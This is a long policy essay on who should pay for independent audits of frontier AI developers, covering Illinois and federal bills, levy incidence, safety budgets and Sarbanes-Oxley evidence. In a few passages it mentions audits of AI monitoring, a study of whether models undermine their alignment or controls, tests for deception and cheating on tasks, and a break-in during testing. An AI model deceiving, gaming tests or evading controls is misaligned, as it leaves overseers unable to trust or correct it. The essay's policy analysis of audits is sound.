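But the commercial benefit can't be very large, or developers would already be buying deep audits without a law requiring them. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* argues that demand for independent assurance doesn't reflect its value and depends on regulation, liability or market expectations. A developer that receives a damning report also gains no trust from it, but would still owe the fee under every current proposal. The case for charging it therefore has to rest on something other than benefit.

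The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Taxpayers would have good reason to refuse to pay for audits like that.

One argument for making developers pay is that they can afford it. The year-long, fifteen-person audit estimated earlier would cost about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue. It would cost a developer just above the Illinois threshold 1.4% of its revenue, which could be a large part of its profit. But taxpayers could afford audits too, since labor for ten of them would cost about 20 cents per American. Affordability is a reason to reject the complaint that audits would cripple large developers, but not a reason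 to charge them rather than someone else who could pay.

### Other people benefit too

Any number of customers can rely on the same published audit report, and a developer can't charge everyone who is safer because of it. A rival that reads about a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring can check its own system without paying for the audit. Economists call goods like this public goods, and companies tend to buy too little of them.

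Suppose an audit costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to the developer, $500,000 to each of four large customers and $2 million to the general public. The total benefit is $5 million, so somebody ought to buy the audit, but it isn't worth $3 million to any single party.

If the law already requires a developer to buy an audit, a subsidy doesn't produce another audit and only shifts the cost to whoever funds the subsidy. The developer may also recover part of the cost if customers who value the audit pay more for its products.

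The public-good argument applies better to audits that go deeper than the law requires, and to the tools that every auditor needs. Anthropic gave a good example in its 2023 comment. Academics spent about 2.5 person-years building BBQ, a set of questions that measures social bias in language models, but no working public implementation existed at the time, so each developer had to write its own. Paying once for a shared version would have been cheaper than having every developer, and later every auditor, repeat the work.

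### What the state owes for imposing a duty

Another argument for sharing the cost is that when the state orders a private business to do something for public safety, the public should pay at least part of the cost. Courts similarly pay jurors a little for their time.

However, jurors did nothing to create the trial, whereas a frontier developer chose the activity that makes an audit necessary. Governments usually leave the people they regulate to pay for complying with safety rules. Drivers in New York pay for their own emissions tests even though everyone benefits from cleaner air. If requiring something were enough to oblige the state to pay for it, the state would also have to pay for fire exits and seat belts.

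A narrower and more convincing argument is that the state should cover the costs that its own vague or overlapping rules create. NetChoice (2026) testified in Illinois that frontier safety audits have no recognized standards or established methods, and that neither companies nor auditors can tell what the bill means by "meaningful human oversight". If six developers each spent $300,000 on lawyers and auditors to work out what the bill requires, they would together spend $1.8 million answering the same question.

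Official guidance would cost far less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) suggests that the Illinois agency in charge could issue nonbinding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Developers might still pay for it, because the act charges them the agency's expected costs, but they would pay once instead of six times.

### Paying without choosing

Public funding might make auditors independent of developers, but a compulsory levy can do that with developers' money. Public funding also brings political pressure, as the troubles at the US government's testing center suggest.

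Even if developers should pay for audits, it doesn't follow that they should choose their auditors. American judges can appoint an expert witness in a civil case and make the parties pay, but paying doesn't entitle either side to pick the expert. In Gujarat, plants now pay a fixed fee for audits by firms assigned to them at random.

Calabresi's argument doesn't clearly support letting a developer choose its auditor. The developer knows its systems best, so it may know which auditor could examine them most efficiently, but it may also know which would be easiest to satisfy. The argument from trust counts against letting the developer choose, because customers have more reason to believe a report if someone else appointed the auditor.

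Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, but it suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. It also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

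The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The fees would be opt-in, so a developer that dislikes being assigned an auditor could presumably stay out, which a compulsory fee would prevent.

### Who ends up poorer

People often assume that companies simply pass the cost of regulation on to their customers. For a fixed yearly audit fee, that is mostly wrong in the short run. Suppose a developer sells *q*(*p*) units at price *p*, each unit costs *c* to provide, and the audit costs *F*. Its profit is

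(*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*) − *F*.

The audit fee, *F*, is the same whatever price the developer charges, so the most profitable price doesn't change. The fee therefore comes out of profits and falls on the owners, who at AI companies often include employees with shares. Over time the owners may respond by investing less, and a high enough fee could keep a new company out of the market.

A levy on sales is different because it makes each additional sale less profitable. The share of the levy that buyers bear depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *e_d*, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply, *e_s*, is the percentage by which the amount sellers offer increases with the same price rise.

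If buyers pay *p* and the levy is *t* per unit, sellers keep *p* − *t*, and a competitive market settles where demand at *p* equals supply at *p* − *t*. For a small levy, the price buyers pay then rises by this fraction of *t*:

*e_s* / (*e_s* + *e_d*).

The side of the market that can adjust less easily bears more of the cost. In an invented example, a levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of yearly AI sales raises about $50 million, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. At first, developers can't get many more chips, so the elasticity of supply is only 0.5. Buyers bear 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 25% of the levy, which is $12.5 million. A few years later, developers can build data centers more freely, and the elasticity of supply has risen to 3. Buyers then bear 3 / (3 + 1.5), or about 67%, which is about $33 million. The rest falls on the developers' owners and perhaps on their suppliers.

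The formula is at best a rough guide because frontier AI has so few sellers. A monopolist with constant unit costs would pass on half of a per-unit levy if demand fell in a straight line as the price rose. With some other demand curves, it would raise its price by more than the levy. Developers would have to absorb more of the levy if customers could easily switch to a model it doesn't cover, such as a foreign one with freely downloadable weights.

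Whether passing the cost on to customers is a problem depends on why developers were supposed to pay. On Pigou's reasoning it is fine, because a price that reflects the cost of a risk discourages people from using too much of the risky product. A levy on sales would do this crudely, since sales are only a loose guide to risk. If developers should instead pay because they are rich or because they profit from the audit, passing the cost on defeats the purpose, and a fixed fee would be a better way than a levy to make the owners pay.

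Taxpayers also bear part of the cost when a profitable developer pays. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21%, and companies can normally deduct a business expense like an audit. Deducting a $2.3 million fee would save the developer $483,000 in tax, reducing its net cost to about $1.8 million.

A loss-making developer has no tax bill to reduce that year. It can carry the loss forward, but if it first uses the deduction five years later, the saving is worth only about $300,000 today at a 10% discount rate. If it never makes a profit, the saving is worth nothing. The same invoice therefore costs a loss-making developer more than it costs a profitable one, and the loss-making developer's investors cover the difference.

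### Who supports which arrangement

The dispute over compulsory audits is older than the Illinois act. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected public comments on AI accountability. According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group called audit costs modest relative to the overall cost of developing AI. Both could be right, because the inquiry covered AI companies of every size, and a sum that hardly matters to a frontier developer could be a serious expense for a small business.

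NTIA favored requiring independent evaluations where the risk warranted them, and thought the costs were manageable. It listed several ways to reduce them, including a shared board to develop standards, compliance help from government or industry associations, and tools that let auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data.

OpenAI told the inquiry that voluntary commitments should be enough, at least for matters such as testing before release, but its position has since changed. In May 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the Illinois bill, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. OpenAI now wants federal law to make large developers retain an independent auditor every year. It also wants public money for the government's testing center, which would certify outside assessors and could give grants to new assessment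 organizations. Developers would therefore pay for their own audits, while taxpayers would help build the profession. OpenAI doesn't propose that anyone other than the developer assign the auditor.

OpenAI's support for audits doesn't extend to every state's version of them. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, counts independent audits among the core elements that state laws should share, but objects to a patchwork of differing requirements. (Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.)

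In 2023, Anthropic was already asking for compulsory outside testing before release. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic, unlike its peers, supported a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. At the published estimate for an AAL-1 audit, three evaluations a year would cost each developer $0.9 million to $1.8 million. That is little for a company of Anthropic's size, so its support is better evidence that it is willing to be examined than that it is willing to pay.

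The trade groups that opposed the Illinois bill, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, mainly argued that compulsory audits were premature. The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* (2026) similarly warned that companies could break the law simply because there weren't enough qualified auditors to hire. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers have until 2028 to prepare, that the act requires only a fairly modest compliance audit, and that requiring audits will encourage people to develop the missing standards. That reply is reasonable, though it depends on auditors and standard-setters starting soon.

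Cost came up mostly in connection with start-ups. Jeremy Kudon, who heads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Illinois senators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The act requires only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to buy an audit. Kudon responded that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, CNHI reports.

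In a letter opposing a similar Massachusetts amendment, the trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) also warned of burdens on small businesses and start-ups, although the amendment's audit requirement applied only to large frontier developers. They asked the state to first study whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would use.

In their letters, NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association, CCIA, and SIIA did not ask the state to pay for the audits. That would be an obvious request if the fee were their main worry. They may care more about avoiding the duty to be audited, or may expect public money to come with closer supervision.

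People who want stronger audits disagree about payment too. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield prefers licensed private verifiers to simply funding the government's testing center, because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists also wants private auditors, but would not let developers choose their own.

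Lawmakers have mostly talked about which companies to cover. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Republican sponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill for sparing smaller innovators by basing coverage on research spending. None of the six sponsors quoted there mentions who should pay the auditors.

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law in September 2026, along with a law creating a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and on what should count as an adequate audit.

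## Whether the money should come from the safety budget

The safety budget is an obvious place for a developer to charge an audit. It covers the money, staff and computing power the company sets aside for making its models safe. If that budget is fixed, anything spent on an audit comes out of safety research, so the audit could conceivably leave the company's models less safe.

### When an audit displaces research

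Suppose a safety team has 100 people and a budget of $50 million a year. If management keeps that budget fixed and charges the team for the ten-person audit, estimated earlier at $2.3 million, the fee alone would use up the funding for four to five researchers. Hosting the auditors could take another 2.5 staff-years, for a total loss of about 7% of the team's capacity.

If the company pays the fee from general funds, the team keeps its $50 million and loses only the 2.5 staff-years, or less if engineers and lawyers from other departments do some of the hosting.

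The richest developers can probably fund audits without taking money from their safety budgets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and METR doesn't charge for its reviews anyway. If an audit did reduce funding for Anthropic's safety researchers, it would be because management chose to cut it. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks the company's filing for investors plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

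Computing power is closer to fixed, since developers order chips long in advance. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides a fixed stock of computing power among safety research, customers and research that makes models more capable. Extra safety work can then use computing power that would have gone to customers or capability research. In one baseline case, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety work produces results, and the model isn't about audits. But it shows that safety's share can change even when the total is fixed, so an audit displaces safety research only if management protects the other allocations first.

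### What developers spend on safety

There is little public data on how much AI developers spend on safety. American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, but not the share spent on safety.

The most useful disclosure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI took about 12%. One week is a short sample, and a single large training run could change the share a lot. Safety's share of staff or money could be higher, because some safety research needs many people and little computing.

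OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If half of that went to research and development, and safety's share matched Anthropic's 6%, OpenAI would spend $1.5 billion on computing for safety, more than 200 times the labor cost of the fifteen-person audit. Both assumptions are guesses.

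The total also depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Including that cost would make OpenAI's safety budget look much bigger, even though it would fund no additional research.

Estimates of staff numbers are cruder. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

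Publications offer another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by topic, based on titles, and estimated how safety's share changed over time at each company. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two, because a paper listed in an index isn't equivalent to a blog post on a company's front page. Titles are also a poor guide to how much work went into a paper, and companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, which would make safety's share of research look too high.

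### Two earlier targets

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down requests for computing power from Superalignment, the team responsible for the research. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained publicly about the shortage when he resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it.

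Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the commitment would have lost value quickly because it referred to the computing power OpenAI already had. If a company's supply triples every year, 20% of today's supply is less than 7% of next year's and about 2% of the supply the year after.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although it is a share of computing power, not money. If a law adopted such a target, letting companies count audit fees toward it would do little harm because the fees are so small, but letting them count the cost of monitoring could do much more harm.

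### Staff time is harder to replace

Some audits take time from people who would otherwise be doing safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) work inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes, both of which will take staff time.

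Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two staff-years, worth about $930,000 at AVERI's rate. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. Few OpenAI employees can answer detailed questions about these topics, and most of those few probably work on safety.

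According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a second team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. The staff who run those tests may have to explain them to the reviewers while testing new models. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits create friction for safety teams as well as for developers.

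A developer still has work to do after the auditors finish investigating. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic was speeding up its research, someone at the company had to decide which evidence to redact. That requires someone who understands both the research and what a competitor could learn from it.

Hiring can't solve this quickly, because audit firms recruit from the same small pool. Auditing ten developers with fifteen-person teams would take 150 people from a specialist workforce of a few hundred. If many of them left safety research, auditing would displace research across the industry even if every developer paid for the audits from a separate budget.

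A developer can reduce the burden by assigning a few people outside the safety team to handle auditors' requests, and by not scheduling audits in the weeks before a major release. Deeper access might also help, since auditors who can search internal records themselves have fewer questions for staff.

### Evidence from hospitals and factories

Economists have a standard explanation for why compliance might crowd out better work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that rewarding people for tasks that are easy to measure draws their effort away from their other tasks. A safety team that has to satisfy an auditor might spend more time polishing its documents and less time looking for unfamiliar dangers.

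Quality reporting can be a large burden for hospitals. A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that Johns Hopkins Hospital spent about 108,000 staff hours and more than $5 million a year reporting 162 quality measures. The study didn't test whether the reporting made patient care worse, so it doesn't show that reporting crowds out care.

Workplace inspections provide a better test, because California's safety regulator chose some of the workplaces at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that injury rates at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected ones. They found no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Even if dealing with inspectors took time away from useful safety work, the inspections reduced injuries overall. In Gujarat, too, better audits reduced pollution.

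Much of the safety work in frontier AI is still research, whereas a factory manager usually knows how to guard a machine. An auditor who asks an AI developer for six months of paperwork about a problem nobody can solve yet might therefore take a lot away from research, while a factory inspector who asks for a known fix takes little.

### What a safety team gets in return

The hours spent on an audit aren't necessarily lost to safety. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring with about $28,000 worth of labor, and Anthropic's own staff probably wouldn't usually have found more for that price.

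Outsiders may also notice problems with the tests. If OpenAI's tests miss some kinds of deception, researchers who rely on them could spend months improving a score that means little. A six-week review that catches this could save more research time than it uses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it wants to do this embedded work, but the break-in did happen during OpenAI's own testing, before any public release.

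An audit can also strengthen a safety team inside the company. The Superalignment team's leaders could complain about their computing power, but no outsider was checking whether OpenAI kept its promise. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures that include how it allocates computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that every AI company regularly disclose its use of computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosure. If such an auditor had reported in late 2023 that Superalignment wasn't getting its share, OpenAI's management would at least have had to explain why.

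### Choosing a budget line

The company's total cost is the same whichever department pays. But the department that pays often manages the contract as well, which gives it influence over the auditor.

| Budget line | Who would probably manage the auditor | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Researchers whose work the auditor examines | Well-informed questions, but every dollar saved on the audit can go to research |
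| Legal and compliance | Company lawyers | Research money is safer, but lawyers may prefer a narrow scope and cautious wording |
| Board's audit committee | Directors | The most distance from management, but perhaps little technical knowledge |
| Product cost | Managers responsible for releases | The budget can grow with the business, but managers will want to avoid delays |

Charging the safety team looks like the worst choice. Its members may want a thorough audit in principle, but they would have to give up their own projects to pay for it, and the auditor may criticize their work.

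A company can also separate paying for an audit from managing it. It could count audits as a cost of selling its products, and let a board committee choose the auditor, agree on the scope and receive the report. OpenAI already treats its new monitoring somewhat like a product cost, since the expense rises with the work covered and the company says it won't bill customers for it.

Financial audits offer a precedent. Since 2002, American law has made a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its accounting firm. The committee's members must be independent directors. To oversee safety audits, they would need technical advice from someone who doesn't report to the head of research. Gomez and colleagues describe one possible arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company works with outside specialists.

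A committee is only as independent as the people who appoint the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even independent directors work for the company, so a committee can't replace an auditor chosen by someone outside the company.

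### Could a law make audit spending additional?

The payment clauses in the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act don't specify which budget a developer should use. A law could forbid developers from charging audits to their safety research budgets, but management could comply and then give the safety team less money the following year. To prove that audit spending added to safety spending rather than replacing it, a regulator would have to know what the company would have spent on safety without the audit.

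Under American education law, federal money for schools with many poor children must add to state and local funding instead of replacing it, and districts generally have to keep up at least 90% of the previous year's spending. A comparable rule for AI developers might require them to spend at least as much on safety, excluding audits, as they did the year before. But a company whose research budget had tripled could comply by keeping safety spending flat, which would cut safety's share of the budget by two-thirds.

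A minimum share of computing power set aside for safety would grow with a company's total computing power. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A fuller version of the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies log the chip-hours behind every workload, along with details such as the model and the user. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method couldn't withstand companies determined to cheat, and estimate that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%. Depending on how that error was spread, it could be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported.

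Safety spending would be hard to define even with perfect records. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as safety work, but it also improves the product. A company that needed to reach a quota could relabel a lot of ordinary research as safety work.

Disclosure would be easier to enforce than a quota. Developers could publish what they spend on audits each year, and how much computing power and how many staff they devote to safety research, using consistent definitions. Readers could then see whether research shrank after audits became compulsory, though not whether the audits were the reason. A law could also require developers to assign separate staff to auditors' routine requests, which would protect researchers' time more directly than any rule about the fee.

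## How the cost falls on smaller firms and nonprofits

A large developer can easily assign separate staff to help auditors, but a start-up with 60 employees may have nobody outside its research team who can explain its systems. The fee is also a problem for small organizations, because an auditor has to learn how a developer works, set up secure equipment and write a report even if the client is tiny.

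### What an audit would cost at each legal threshold

Suppose an audit costs a fixed amount *F* plus a fraction *v* of the developer's yearly revenue *R*. As a share of revenue, the cost is then

*F* / *R* + *v*.

If each developer paid a fixed $2 million plus 0.005% of its revenue, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $4.5 million, or 0.009% of its revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay about $2 million, or about 0.4%, which is about 45 times as large a share.

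The size thresholds in the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act determine how small an audited company can be. The table below applies a flat audit cost of $5 million a year to a developer right at each threshold. That figure lies between the costs given earlier for ten-person and fifteen-person audits.

| Threshold | Cost of audits | Share of revenue | Share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | $15 million over 36 months | 30% of $50 million | 1.5% of $1 billion |
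| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | $15 million over 36 months | 0.3% of $5 billion | 0.15% of $10 billion |
| Illinois | $5 million in a year | 1% of $500 million | No spending test |

A company that spends $1 billion on AI while selling $50 million of services relies on its investors' money, so the audit's cost as a share of AI spending (1.5%) is a better guide to whether it can pay than the cost as a share of revenue (30%). Its low revenue matters mainly because it has few customers who could share the cost.

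A developer at the lower federal threshold would probably also buy a cheaper audit. An AAL-1 audit at the top of the published range, $600,000 a year, would equal 3.6% of its revenue and 0.18% of its AI spending. A very large developer would need an IVO's assessment as well as a compliance audit, so its shares could be double those in the table.

### Which developers are near the thresholds

The best-known developers are far above these thresholds. Anthropic took in more than three times the $5 billion revenue threshold in a single quarter, and OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about five times the $10 billion spending threshold. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX all have far more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so in Illinois their duty depends only on whether they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

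The companies closer to the lower thresholds are well-funded start-ups. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion that July, and Reflection AI, which plans to release its model weights, raised the same amount in October. Any of them could reach $1 billion in AI spending. They don't publish accounts or training figures, so outsiders can't tell exactly how close they are to the thresholds.

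If Safe Superintelligence trained a model above the computing threshold but sold less than $50 million of services over 36 months, neither law would require an audit, however much it spent on AI. That seems a serious gap, since a company can train a dangerous model before it has any customers.

### Small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best evidence on how audits affect small companies comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Section 404(a) requires the managers of listed American companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine those controls too. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million have never had to meet the second requirement, so researchers can compare companies above and below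 that threshold.

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that audits already cost small companies relatively more before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that the gap then widened. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion.

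Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold to separate the act's effects from other changes at the time. Companies that had to comply reported earnings more conservatively, as Congress intended, but small companies lost market value, and for their shareholders the costs outweighed the benefits. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, note that Iliev found a 98% increase in audit fees.

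More recent increases look smaller. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid for early checks. The sample is too small to represent all listed companies, and some pay much more. One biotechnology company expected its audit fees to double from $500,000 to $1 million and expected another $400,000 in internal costs.

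In a survey that GAO cites, internal compliance costs grew slowly with company size. Companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

Ewens and colleagues found that when a company's public float was 1% larger, its section 404 costs were only about 0.46% higher. A company with ten times the public float therefore paid about 2.9 times as much (10^0.456 ≈ 2.9).

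The same relationship gives a rough idea of what a smaller AI audit might cost. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, is about 136 times the Illinois threshold. If a fifteen-person audit of Anthropic costs $7 million, an audit of a firm at the threshold would cost about $750,000, or 0.15% of its revenue. That share is about fifteen times Anthropic's, but a ninth of the 1.4% the smaller firm would pay for the full fifteen-person team. The estimate could easily be too low, because accountants have had decades to simplify small audits and nobody has done that for AI.

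### Did companies stay small or leave?

Some companies avoided growing past the threshold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies below the threshold with somewhat larger ones, before and after the act. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. The regulator measured public float once a year, at the end of the second fiscal quarter. Exempt companies also announced more bad news and lower earnings in that quarter, which would have reduced their share price, and therefore their float, when it was measured.

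Ewens and colleagues also found an unusual number of companies just below $75 million, but concluded that most got there by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. Their data run from 1994 to 2018, whereas Gao and colleagues studied a few years when the exemption was still temporary, so Ewens and colleagues probably give the better picture of the long run. But compliance may have affected companies' real work too. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies subject to section 404 later obtained fewer patents than exempt ones, especially if they were short of money.

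Ewens and colleagues also estimate the cost of compliance from how far companies would shrink to avoid the rules. The largest company that found it worth shrinking would otherwise have had a float of about $94.5 million, and they infer that compliance would have cost it $122,000 a year after subtracting any benefits, such as cheaper capital. In surveys, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000. The gap may reflect real benefits, but companies that want an exemption also have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and legislators should expect AI developers to do the same.

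Other companies "went dark", or stopped filing public reports. In 2003, 198 companies did so, up from 67 the year before, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?*. *Why do firms go dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) attributes most of the increase to Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of these companies had poor prospects or couldn't easily afford to comply, but some had controlling insiders who apparently wanted to protect their own privileges from scrutiny.

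Sarbanes-Oxley had little effect on the number of listed companies. Ewens and colleagues estimate that without the law, a venture-backed start-up's yearly chance of going public after 2000 would have been 0.96% instead of 0.95%. About 82% of these start-ups would have been small enough for the exemption. Compliance costs also didn't noticeably push listed companies to go private.

An AI developer could similarly train a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The public would then have a model that is almost as capable but has not been audited. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests are harder to manipulate than public float was, because they cover a rolling 36 months and apply again on the first day of each month.

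### What the exemption did to financial reporting

Exempting small companies had a cost too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimate that exempt companies as a group saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But a few wrongly reported that their controls were working, and their shareholders bore the losses. Failing to fix the controls reduced these companies' operating performance by $719 million, and hiding the problems delayed a $935 million fall in their market value, so people who bought shares in the meantime overpaid.

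The comparison would probably be worse for AI, because many of the people harmed by a missed problem would have no connection to the developer and no share in the savings.

Evidence on how often companies had to correct their accounts is less clear. GAO cites figures showing that, from 2014 to 2016, 2.5% of ordinary exempt companies made a serious correction each year, compared with 2.7% of medium-sized companies that were required to have the audit. The rate was 4% for "emerging growth companies", which are exempt for up to five years after listing. Those companies are young, so inexperience may explain more of the difference than the missing audit. Auditors also miss many problems, and in one study of companies that later corrected their accounts, only 34% had received a warning from their auditor beforehand.

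Some of the benefit may also come without a full audit. Small companies disclosed many more weaknesses when they had their first section 404(b) audit, but Kinney and Shepardson (2011) found a similar increase at exempt companies once managers had to publish their own assessment. Together with the evidence on misreporting, this suggests requiring a public self-assessment from every small developer and sending auditors to check some of them at random.

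The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has changed its view of the trade-off. In 2011 its staff studied companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million and found no evidence that savings would justify the loss of investor protection (Claims Journal, 2011). In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the outside check only at companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimates that the proposal would newly exempt 26.7% of listed companies (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*).

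Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress meant relief for emerging companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make lighter rules the permanent default for about 81% of the companies the SEC analyzed. Exemptions for AI developers could spread in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, but officials could only raise them.

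### Medical devices in Europe

Europe's rules on medical devices show that waiting for an auditor can hurt small companies as much as paying for one. Since May 2021, manufacturers of most higher-risk devices have needed a new certificate from a "notified body", a private organization approved by a government. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. By October 2022, according to European Commission figures, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, while nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were still due to expire.

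An advisory group of national regulators asked the notified bodies to set aside capacity for small manufacturers and first-time applicants. Then, in 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to audit, but also far fewer auditors. A firm that can accept only three clients will probably prefer Google to a start-up that has messy records and might run out of money. The FRONTIER Act could make this worse for very large developers, because the countdown to their first IVO assessment begins as soon as one licensed IVO has room for a client. If only one had room, it could charge nearly whatever it liked. Regulators could delay the deadline until several had room, or let a developer postpone its audit if it could prove that every qualified firm had turned it down.

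### Nonprofits, universities and open-weight developers

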